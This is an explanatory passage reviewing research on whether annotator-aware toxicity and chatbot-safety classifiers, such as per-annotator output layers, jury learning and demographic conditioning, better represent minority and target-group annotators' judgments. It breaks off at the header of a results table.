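# Do annotator-aware models represent minority perspectives better in harm classification?

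## Whose judgments count as minority judgments, and how a model can take account of them

Online platforms and AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to find toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled. Because people disagree about what is toxic, dataset builders usually ask several annotators to label each text and keep the label that most of them chose. Developers then treat this majority-vote label as correct when they train and test the classifier. Annotator-aware models instead predict the label that a particular person or group would give. Supporters hope these models will represent the people whose judgments are outvoted.

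### What majority vote discards

Suppose five annotators read a comment arguing that no sensible company would let women do the hiring. Four label it "not toxic" and one labels it "toxic". If the classifier's training data include only the majority label, "not toxic", the comment looks the same as one on which all five agreed. Nobody can tell from those data who objected, or whether the same person objects to every comment of this kind.

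Splits like this are common. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Among the comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", 72% had at least one annotator who saw some toxicity. This figure probably overstates disagreement about ordinary comments, since the team drew more comments from the range where a pilot group had disagreed most.

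Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority-vote labels represent individual annotators. They computed each annotator's agreement with the majority label as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When annotators marked Reddit posts for disgust, 27 of the 82 scored below 0.3. In a dataset about positive and negative sentiment, around a third of the 1,481 annotators also scored below 0.3.

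Some of these lost labels came from careless clicks or misread instructions, so losing them does little harm. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a small, readable set of rules to each annotator's labels in DICES-350, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations. Annotators were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even where the chatbot answered safely. A model that predicts those labels perfectly reproduces a misunderstanding of the task. Other dissent in the same data looks more like a real difference of judgment. Some annotators thought a chatbot had not done enough if it changed the subject without correcting the user, and the instructions did not settle the point.

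### Three kinds of minority

Researchers on this topic use "minority" for at least three kinds of people, and a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

The fifth annotator may be a woman, which would make her a target-group member, someone who belongs to the group that the text demeans. Target-group members often judge such texts differently from bystanders. But women are not a numerical minority among annotators; they made up 52% of the pool that Kumar and colleagues recruited.

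The fifth annotator could instead be a Black man. He belongs to a demographic minority in the United States, but the comment does not attack him. "Demographic minority" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean a group that is small in the annotator pool or one that is disadvantaged in society. When researchers balance their pool, a disadvantaged group need not be small. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, balanced the pool for DICES-350. After quality checks they had 23 Black and 25 White annotators, so the Black group was socially disadvantaged but almost as large as the White one.

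The annotator could also be a White man who marks almost anything rude as toxic. That makes him a dissenting annotator, someone whose labels often differ from other people's labels on the same texts, regardless of demographics. The comment does not target him and his group is not small, but majority vote may overrule him more often than it overrules the woman or the Black man.

In practice, these kinds of people seem to overlap only loosely, judging by the agreement scores that Prabhakaran and colleagues report. In the sentiment dataset, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority-vote label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. But the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority more closely than a randomly chosen White annotator about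 45% of the time. Majority vote under-represented Black annotators on average, but race was a poor predictor of who dissented. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference.

Demographic minorities also differ in whether they rate comments as more or less offensive. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked a sample of Americans to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and compared groups while holding other attributes constant. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators, the comparison group, and Hispanic annotators rated them 0.41 points lower. Non-binary annotators rated them 0.24 points lower than men. A classifier that flags more comments would agree more with some of these groups and less with others.

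Kumar and colleagues also found mixed results. The odds that LGBTQ+ annotators called a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other annotators, but the odds ratio for racial and ethnic minorities was only 1.13. Some larger effects had little to do with minority status. The odds ratio was 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important, compared with those to whom it was not, and 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content.

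Oesterling and colleagues studied groups rather than individuals, comparing each demographic group's majority label with the overall majority label. For most groups, they found recurring types of conversation that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Because their rules can only add reasons to call a conversation unsafe, they would not detect a group that is more lenient than the majority.

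### What information a model can use about an annotator

A text-only model receives the text and nothing about the person judging it, and therefore gives the same prediction for all five annotators. To give different predictions it needs some information that differs between them:

- An annotator ID is an arbitrary code. It means nothing by itself, but if the training data hold enough labels under that code, the model can learn the person's habits.
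- Past labels can also enter as a summary. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, estimated each annotator's severity, one number for how strict or lenient the person is overall, and supplied it to their model along with the text.
- Survey answers cover attitudes and experiences. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, had annotators respond to 36 statements about morality and turned the answers into scores for six values, among them care, loyalty and purity.
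- Demographics, such as race, gender, age and education, are easy to ask for and available even for people who have never labeled anything, but they account for only a small part of the differences between annotators.

The severity number shows what a summary can miss. Kennedy and colleagues model the log-odds that annotator $j$ gives comment $n$ a certain label, and not the next lower one, as

$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

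Here $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment and $\alpha_j$ the severity of the annotator, while $\delta_i$ and $\tau_k$ depend on the question and on the step between labels. The annotator's term shifts every comment by the same amount, so this model can't distinguish two people with the same severity, even if one is strict about insults to women and the other about insults to religion. A model that uses annotator IDs can learn that difference if it has enough labels from each person.

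One way to supply the information is to give each annotator a separate output layer, a last stage of the model that serves only that person. Another is to use a learned embedding, a list of numbers for each annotator that training adjusts until the list and the text together predict that person's labels well. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that embeddings can handle thousands of annotators who each gave few labels, while separate layers cannot.

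A large language model can be given information about an annotator as plain text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) put a line before each text with various combinations of the annotator's ID number, race, age, gender and education, then trained the model on the labels those annotators gave. Prompting also gives the model a description of a person and asks it to judge as that person would, but involves no training on annotators' labels. The model therefore has to rely on whatever associations between groups and opinions it picked up from its general training. Supplying an annotator's attributes, whether in training or in a prompt, is called demographic conditioning.

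### One output layer per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built the best-known separate-layer model. They tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labeled the posts as hate speech or not, and each post received about three labels.

1. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. All annotators share this part.
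2. Eighteen small output layers, one per annotator, each turn those numbers into a probability that their annotator would call the post hate speech.
3. In training, only the annotators who labeled a post count. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 labeled it, the procedure compares the predictions of layers 2, 7 and 11 with the three labels, adds up the errors, and adjusts those three layers and the shared part.
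4. For a new post, all eighteen layers make a prediction. A user of the model can keep the eighteen answers apart or take their majority.

In symbols, training minimizes

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labeled post $x_i$, $y_{ij}$ is the label from annotator $j$, $p_j(x_i)$ is the prediction of that annotator's layer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Each layer learns from one person's labels, while the shared part learns from everybody's. Sharing turned out to matter. When the team trained eighteen entirely separate models, the annotators with few labels ended up with weak ones, and the combined result was worse than that of an ordinary classifier.

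The team scored the models with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are hate speech according to the labels) and recall (the share of hate speech that the model flags). An ordinary classifier, trained and tested on majority-vote labels, reached an F1 of 57.32. The majority vote of the eighteen predictions reached 59.49 on the same labels. On the labels of individual annotators, the eighteen layers reached 63.20.

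This was an encouraging result in 2021. Modelling the annotators separately did not reduce accuracy on majority-vote labels and added less than two minutes to a training run of about twenty. But it is weak evidence about minority perspectives. The score of 59.49 measures agreement with the majority, and 63.20 comes from a different task, as Davani and colleagues warn, so it is not a six-point gain over 57.32. They report no score for a text-only model on individual labels, so it is unclear how much the separate layers helped. The 63.20 score also pools all labels, so annotators who labelled the most items count the most. The annotators appear only as anonymous IDs, with no breakdown by demographic group. The team writes that its method "likely preserves minority perspectives", which may be true, but they did not measure it.

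Of the two components of the F1 score, precision rose from 49.53 to 59.03 and recall fell from 68.78 to 59.98. The new model wrongly flagged fewer posts as hateful but missed more of the posts that most annotators considered hateful.

The design also needs many labels from each annotator. Annotators of the Gab posts labeled about 4,800 posts each on average. On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts, the model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. After the team dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 training labels, the model did better on four, mostly by small margins. Dropping annotators with few labels is an awkward remedy if the aim is to represent people who are under-represented in the data.

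### Seen and unseen annotators

A person who joins after training has no output layer. Whether this matters depends on the model's intended use, and how researchers split their data into training and test sets determines which use they are testing.

Orlikowski and colleagues split the data in both ways. In one test, the model predicts how seen annotators, whose other labels it has trained on, judge texts that are new to it. In the other, it predicts the judgments of unseen annotators, none of whose labels it has trained on, although it may have trained on other people's labels for the same texts.

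A platform that asks its users to rate fifty comments and then adjusts their filters needs a model that predicts well for seen annotators. A company that wants to know how older Black women would judge its chatbot, but has no labels from them, needs a model that predicts well for unseen annotators. An annotator ID can help only with seen annotators, because a model cannot learn anything about an ID that never occurred in training. Demographics and survey answers could in principle help with both. Success with seen annotators is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about groups, because it may instead have learned about the individuals in the data.

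### Lower error and a smaller gap

Where annotators give ratings on a scale, researchers often report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose five annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. A text-only model that predicts 1 is exactly right for four annotators and off by 4 for the fifth, which gives an MAE of 0.8. If it instead predicts the average rating, 1.8, the MAE rises to 1.28. The model gets its best score in this example by ignoring the dissenting annotator, and researchers can see this only if they also calculate the error separately for each annotator or group.

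Plain accuracy has a similar weakness when the labels are categories. If 80 of 100 labels are "not toxic", a model that always predicts "not toxic" is 80% accurate but never detects toxic content. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions within each true category, so this model scores 50%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, which gives 0.44. Both measures count a rare category as much as a common one, but they don't show how well a model predicts the labels of minority annotators unless they are computed separately for each annotator group.

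Scores for each group can be used to test two separate claims, that the error for minority annotators falls and that the gap between them and everyone else closes. For example, if an annotator-aware model lowers the MAE for Black annotators from 1.00 to 0.90 and for all others from 0.80 to 0.60, Black annotators get better predictions, but the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.30. A gap can also close because the predictions for everyone else get worse. Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences between groups without stating which outcome would count as fair.

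### The datasets

A few datasets recur in the experiments. For Measuring Hate Speech, the table gives figures for the public release, taken from the *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*. The full collection by Kennedy and colleagues is larger, with 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of social media comments, five-point scale | 107,620 | 17,280 | 5 |
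| POPQUORN offensiveness, Pei and Jurgens | Offensiveness of Reddit comments, 1 to 5 | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 on average |
| POPQUORN politeness, Pei and Jurgens | Politeness of emails, 1 to 5 | 3,718 | 506 | 6.7 on average |
| DICES-990, Aroyo and colleagues | Safety of chatbot conversations | 990 | 173 | 60 to 70 |
| DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues | Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 123 (104 after quality checks) |
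| D3CODE, Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness of online comments, five-point scale | 4,554 | 4,309 | At least 24 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, public release | Ten questions about the hatefulness of comments | 39,565 | 7,912 | 3.4 on average |

These datasets suit different questions. In DICES-350, every annotator judged every conversation, so groups cannot differ because they read different conversations. D3CODE covers 21 countries in eight regions, but as few as three people from a region may have judged a given comment. Several of the collections, including D3CODE and POPQUORN, contain extra borderline comments by design, so error rates on these collections will not match those on everyday traffic.

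Outside DICES, each person gave few labels: 50 in POPQUORN, 40 in D3CODE, and 26 in Measuring Hate Speech. Kumar and colleagues set tasks of 20 comments, but five ratings per comment works out to about 31 per annotator, so some people must have done the task more than once. Thirty-one labels is less than a hundredth of what the average Gab annotator supplied, and it is very little data for learning how one person judges.

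## Jury learning: predicting each annotator in a toxicity dataset

Separate output layers are impractical for the thousands of annotators in the dataset that Kumar and colleagues collected. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead borrows from recommender systems, which predict which films a viewer will like. A recommender can draw on the ratings of similar viewers, so it doesn't have to learn about each viewer from scratch.

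Gordon and colleagues wanted to predict how every annotator in that dataset would rate a new comment. They also wanted whoever runs a classifier to openly choose whose predicted ratings decide the outcome.

### How the model predicts one person's rating

Film recommenders usually have some ratings of a film to work from. A toxicity classifier has to judge comments that nobody has rated yet, so the model must get everything it knows about a comment from the text. It makes a prediction in four steps:

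1. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a list of numbers, the text embedding.
2. Group embeddings represent the annotator's attributes, such as race, gender, age, education and political affiliation. Annotators with the same attribute share an embedding, so training can adjust it using the ratings of the whole group.
3. An annotator embedding, tied to the annotator ID, captures how this person differs from others with the same attributes.
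4. A recommender-style network, called a Deep & Cross Network, joins the embeddings and predicts a rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Its cross layers multiply features together, so that being religious, for instance, can matter more for comments about religion.

If $t(x_i)$ is the text embedding of comment $i$, $g_j$ the group embeddings of annotator $j$ and $a_j$ that person's own embedding, the predicted rating is

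$$\hat{y}_{ij} = f\big(t(x_i),\, g_j,\, a_j\big)$$

Training adjusts the embeddings and the network $f$ to make the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings small.

Gordon and colleagues mention that Kumar and colleagues had already made individual predictions much more accurate by using a fixed offset for each annotator. So some of what a model learns from annotator IDs is probably just how strict each person is overall.

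### From predicted ratings to a verdict

To get a decision, a practitioner fills the seats of a jury, typically twelve, with descriptions such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The software picks annotators who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this 100 times with different annotators in the seats and takes the median of the 100 averages:

$$v(x) = \operatorname{median}_{t=1,\dots,100}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \in J_t}\hat{y}_j(x)\right)$$

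Here $J_t$ is the $t$-th sampled jury. The comment counts as toxic if $v(x)$ is at least 1, the rating for "slightly toxic".

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.5 from women and 0.7 from men for the comment about women and hiring. A jury of four women and eight men gives it an average of 0.97, so it counts as not toxic. With five women and seven men, the average is 1.03 and the comment counts as toxic. The software can search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. A practitioner can also vary the jury by topic, for example by giving women more seats when a post is about women's issues.

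A jury can still outvote some of its members. If one juror in twelve would rate a comment 4 and the rest would rate it 0, the average is 0.33 and the comment stays up. Reserving seats for a group helps most when its members tend to agree with each other. It does little to represent dissenting annotators whose views don't match their demographic group, unless the practitioner picks those annotators individually, which the software allows.

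### Errors for individuals and groups

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments that it had not trained on, with 24,545 individual ratings. Their baseline was a text-only BERTweet classifier trained on aggregated labels. Its mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the full jury learning model. Without the annotator IDs, using only the text and the group attributes, the jury learning model had an MAE of 0.81.

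Of the total improvement of 0.29, about 0.09 came with the attributes and 0.20 with the IDs. The attributes may account for less than 0.09, because the group model also used a different network from the baseline, trained for longer and learned from individual ratings. The team did not test a version with those changes but without attributes.

The results for each group are more direct evidence about minorities than anything in the Gab experiment:

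| Annotators | Number in the test | MAE, baseline | MAE, jury learning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Men | 6,077 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Women | 6,985 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The baseline's error was highest for Black annotators, and it also fell the most for them. It had been 35% higher than the error for Asian annotators, and jury learning reduced that difference to about 5%. The difference between Black and White annotators shrank from 29% to 8%. Error fell for every group in the table and the racial gaps narrowed, so on these figures the model meets two criteria that might be used to judge fairness.

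Some of the groups are small, however. One intersectional group, Hispanic conservative men, had only 54 annotators. The average annotator contributed about two ratings to the test, so a score for this group would be based on roughly 120 ratings. The group sizes also need some caution, since the men and women add up to 13,062, more than the total of 11,262. And because the table covers all comments together, it doesn't show how well the model predicts target-group members' ratings when a comment attacks their own group.

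The team then tested whole juries on 550 comments that had ten ratings each. For each comment, they compared the average of the model's predictions for those ten annotators with the average of their actual ratings. The MAE was 0.27, lower than for individuals because errors about different people partly cancel out. They report 0.41 for the baseline "over aggregate test labels", but don't make clear whether this covers the same 550 comments. If it covers the full test set, the comparison may overstate jury learning's advantage, because most comments in the dataset have only five ratings, which makes their averages noisier and harder to predict.

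### How moderators filled the seats

Deciding who sits on the jury is a value judgment that measuring accuracy can't settle. To see what people would choose, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to put together a twelve-person jury for a hypothetical platform. They analyzed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood the category "Other".

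In the training data, 74% of the annotators were White. Compared with that data, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they were aiming for diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. For the annotators on these juries, the baseline's MAE was 1.05, worse than its 0.90 overall. Jury learning reduced it to 0.62.

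On average, replacing the baseline with a moderator's jury changed 13.6% of decisions between "toxic" and "not toxic". The changes were concentrated on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decision changed and 37.2% of the time about the others.

The 13.6% may not be due entirely to giving minorities more seats, because the comparison changes the model as well as the jury. A jury with the same makeup as the training data might also have disagreed with the baseline on some comments. The team didn't report that comparison, so we don't know how many of the changed classifications came from the moderators' choices.

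Moderators, rather than the groups they were trying to represent, decided the makeup of each jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could leave out a relevant group or seat racist jurors, and they recommend that platforms publish the makeup of their juries.

### Whether the model had already seen the annotators

The test comments were new to the model, but the training data almost certainly included other ratings by the same annotators. Everyone in the dataset rated at least 20 comments, so if the team had held out whole people, the test set would have contained at least 20 ratings from each of them. It contained about two per person on average, and the rest were presumably in the training data. This fits the team's description of the task as predicting how every person in the training data would rate new comments.

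This is a reasonable test for running a jury, because the jurors always come from the dataset. But each Hispanic juror is one of a few hundred Hispanic annotators, and the study doesn't test whether the model's predictions for them would match the views of Hispanic people on the platform.

A later reimplementation suggests that jury learning works better when the test annotators also appear in the training data. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested it on five datasets with a newer text model, ModernBERT. On four of them, annotator overlap between training and test was 85% to 92%, and jury learning was often among the second-best methods. On the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, the overlap was only 40%, and jury learning did much worse than the competing methods. The model gave the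 same default embedding to all annotators it had not seen in training.

The low overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' own model also uses annotator embeddings and had the lowest error for every demographic group on the same split of the toxicity data. That model sends each prediction through a few specialized subnetworks chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. The reimplementation of jury learning may have been poorly suited to this dataset. The method's 2022 success did not carry over to this reimplementation, which used a new text model and a different split of the same data.

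### Whether group information helps once the person is known

Gordon and colleagues tested text alone, text with groups, and text with groups and IDs, but not text with IDs only. If text with IDs only also reached an MAE of 0.61, the group embeddings would add nothing once the model has the annotator's ID.

Given enough ratings from each annotator, recorded attributes may well add nothing to the annotator's ID. They don't change from one comment to the next, so a model could learn their effect from the ID alone. With few ratings per person, group information could still help by pooling the ratings of similar people. The study leaves open which of these happens.

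Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, supply something close to the missing comparison on the same dataset. Instead of an ID, they gave their models a written record of the annotator's past ratings, with or without demographics and survey answers, such as whether the person considers toxic content a problem. Two of the models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, were language models that received this information in a prompt. The other two were networks trained on top of a small and a large OpenAI embedding model. The table shows the MAE for each combination:

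| Information besides the text | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Small embedding | Large embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings and demographics | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Past ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

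Demographics reduced the error slightly, by 0.02 to 0.04, when the model had no other information about the person. Once the model had past ratings, adding demographics made all four models slightly worse.

Demographics look more useful in the bottom two rows, where adding them to past ratings and survey answers lowered the error in every model. The error fell by only 0.01 in three of the four models and by 0.08 in the large embedding model. But that model's scores don't seem stable, because adding survey answers without demographics had raised its error from 0.66 to 0.69. Jaggi and colleagues also replaced the real demographics with ones that another model predicted from the survey answers and past ratings. These predictions contained no new information about the annotators, yet they lowered the large embedding model's error from 0.69 to 0.66. Some of the 0.08 improvement is therefore probably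 due to chance in training or to how the information was presented.

The best score of 0.61 matches that of jury learning. With a stronger text model and no information about the annotator, Jaggi and colleagues reached 0.75, which is lower than the 0.81 that Gordon and colleagues got with group attributes. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests that a weak text model can make annotator information look more valuable than it is.

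The large benefit of IDs did not appear in every experiment either. Jaggi and colleagues also built a model with a learned embedding for each annotator, much like the one in jury learning, but the embedding only reduced the error from 0.81 to about 0.80. Their baseline already received the other information about the annotator, so the embedding had less to add. Fleisig and colleagues also got a different result for IDs on this dataset. Past ratings contain useful information about a person, but a model doesn't always learn it through an ID.

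A person's past ratings can help a model predict their other ratings even if it was not trained on that person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a subset of the same data, with 864 annotators and about 37,000 ratings, and split the annotators evenly between the training and test sets. Their language model predicted each test annotator's ratings from some of that person's other ratings, which were included in the prompt. Adding these ratings improved the predictions significantly, while adding a full set of demographics gave a small gain that was generally not significant. A platform could therefore serve newcomers fairly well by first asking each of them for some ratings.

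Sorensen and colleagues also sorted annotators into a few clusters by how they rated. In the DICES data, two clusters retained 60% of the useful information in people's past ratings. Clusters retained much less in the toxicity data, so those annotators may not fall into a few types, demographic or otherwise.

### A 2026 result in favor of demographics

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion from another subset of this dataset. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that combinations of attributes make a substantial difference, and that earlier researchers found little because they looked at one attribute at a time. Their best model learns a representation of each combination. Training moves two annotators' representations closer together when they agree about a text and further apart when they disagree.

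In their main results, this model had an F1 of 0.645 on individual toxicity labels. A text-only model reached 0.486, and a model with a separate output layer for each annotator reached 0.543, held back by having so few labels per person. The gap between 0.486 and 0.645 looks large, but most of it disappears when they use a different program to encode the text:

| Text encoder | Text only | Attributes added as simple codes | Learned combinations |
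|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (main results) | 0.486 | 0.616 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, adding attributes as simple codes raised the F1 by 0.008, less than the typical variation between training runs. The learned combinations still added about 0.03. This comparison favors the demographic models, because they were trained on individual labels while the text-only model was trained on majority-vote labels. On the Measuring Hate Speech data, which Zhang and Çöltekin also used, the text-only model with RoBERTa scored 0.702 and the best demographic model scored 0.710.

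The remaining gain may come from identifying individual annotators rather than from what groups have in common. Judging by Zhang and Çöltekin's counts, about two thirds of the test annotators had also labeled training texts. In the full dataset, Xu and colleagues counted about 2,500 combinations of six attributes among 17,172 annotators, an average of about seven people per combination. A model could use such a combination as a rough annotator ID, and a shuffled control can test whether it does.

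The model predicted minority annotators surprisingly well in this experiment, with an F1 of 0.685 for non-binary annotators, compared with 0.640 for women and 0.651 for men. But non-binary annotators supplied only 86 of the roughly 16,000 test labels, and Zhang and Çöltekin warn that those comments may just have been easy to judge. They recommend giving all annotators the same set of disputed texts, since random assignment may show people too few comments that attack their own group.

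## Predicting the judgments of the people a text targets

In jury learning, a person has to notice that a comment attacks, for example, gay men, and then put gay men on the jury. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated that step. Their system predicts which group a comment attacks and how annotators from that group would rate it. They argue that members of the target group are usually well suited to judge whether a statement is harmful, because the harm falls on them and they are likely to have the most relevant experience. How much a classifier gains from their judgments depends on how often those judgments differ from other people's.

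### How target-group members rate differently

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American annotators aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments were sampled from those that mentioned African Americans, a third from those that mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third from those that mentioned neither.

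The table gives each specialist pool's odds of choosing a more severe rating, relative to the control pool:

| Rating | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Apart from threats, these differences are small. Kumar and colleagues found much higher odds of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ annotators. Screening may explain part of the contrast. Candidates for Goyal and colleagues' pools had to pass a 50-question test with set answers and saw an explanation for each wrong answer, and the recruiting company kept the highest scorers. This may have trained candidates to judge comments more alike, although the test left out ambiguous comments about the two groups.

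Some disagreements between pools also cancel out in the averages. On about 12% of comments, a specialist pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, in either direction about equally often. One comment said sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All the control annotators called it toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. The pools split the other way on a comment pointing out that a killer was Black and the victims White. Making a classifier stricter on every comment would bring its judgments closer to the African American pool's on the second comment but further from them on the first.

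Some of that 12% must be due to chance, since each average comes from only five ratings. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 0.8, two pools with identical views would still differ by a point or more on about 5% of comments. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no gap. Target-group members may read such comments differently, but raters within any pool probably also disagree more about them, which makes large chance gaps more likely. A second control pool would have helped to separate these two explanations.

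Newer evidence points to a real group difference. In all but one of the datasets it examined, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarized toxicity and hate speech labels to annotators' ethnicity, particularly for African American annotators.

Target-group members also disagree among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that some people in their communities have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Only 21 people took part, and reclaimed slurs are a hard case because so much depends on who is speaking. Still, there may be no group view for a model to predict on posts like these.

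Being the target of a text can bias people's judgment of it, as well as inform it. In an experiment reported in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of abuse aimed at the other. The difference is modest, and a view about vaccines is not much like an ethnic or sexual identity, so I'd be wary of drawing strong conclusions about hate speech from it.

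### Training on target-group labels

A simple way to use target-group judgments is to train an ordinary classifier on them. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on each pool's labels and compared all three with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that was trained on far more data. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one.

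| Model | Synthetic comments | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

Perspective did best on two of the three test sets. The model trained on LGBTQ labels clearly beat it on the third, HateCheck, which tests hate speech classifiers. The model trained on control labels did too, so specialist labels can't be the whole reason. The specialist pools did not label any of these test sets, so the scores don't show whether a model trained on LGBTQ labels matches LGBTQ people's judgments better.

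For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 6,822 posts about eight groups, most with a machine-written conversation around them. They asked three members of the targeted group and three outsiders whether each post would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, but for posts about Asians they more often missed harm that members saw.

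The team then trained the same language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on different labels and tested each version against target-group labels for 669 new posts. Accuracy was 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels, 74.9% after training on the majority vote of both groups, and 75.2% after training on target-group labels. The version trained on target-group labels therefore got about two more posts right than the majority-vote version and about 19 more than the version trained on outsiders' labels. Even the larger difference could partly be chance.

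This suggests that recruiting enough target-group members captures most of the benefit, even if a developer then takes a plain majority vote. It doesn't show that majority vote is harmless, because half of the votes on each post came from target-group members, a much larger share than most minorities would have in an ordinary pool.

### Guessing the target, then predicting the ratings

Fleisig and colleagues worked with the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, where target-group members are often scarce. Their system works in four steps and uses two language models, which they trained separately:

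1. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, reads the comment and writes a list of the groups it targets. It learned to do this from Social Bias Frames, a dataset of posts with the targeted groups marked.
2. The software standardizes the names, so that "Latinx folks" becomes "Hispanic", and looks for annotators whose descriptions match.
3. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, receives the comment along with a description of one annotator in ordinary sentences. The description covers demographics and survey answers, such as which kinds of sites the person uses and whether they consider toxic comments a problem. The model predicts that person's rating from 0 to 4.
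4. The predictions for all matching annotators give an average for the target group and a measure of how much its members disagree.

The team checked the first step by hand on 100 comments. The list of groups was exactly right for 58% of the comments and at least partly right for 81%. Of the missed groups, 33% were racial and 23% were religious.

The matching step limits whom the system can represent. Kumar and colleagues recorded how important religion was to each annotator, but not which religion. Even if GPT-2 recognizes an attack on Muslims, the system cannot find the Muslim annotators.

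The next table compares the full system with a text-only model on the ratings of people in the predicted target group:

| Error in predicting | Text only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
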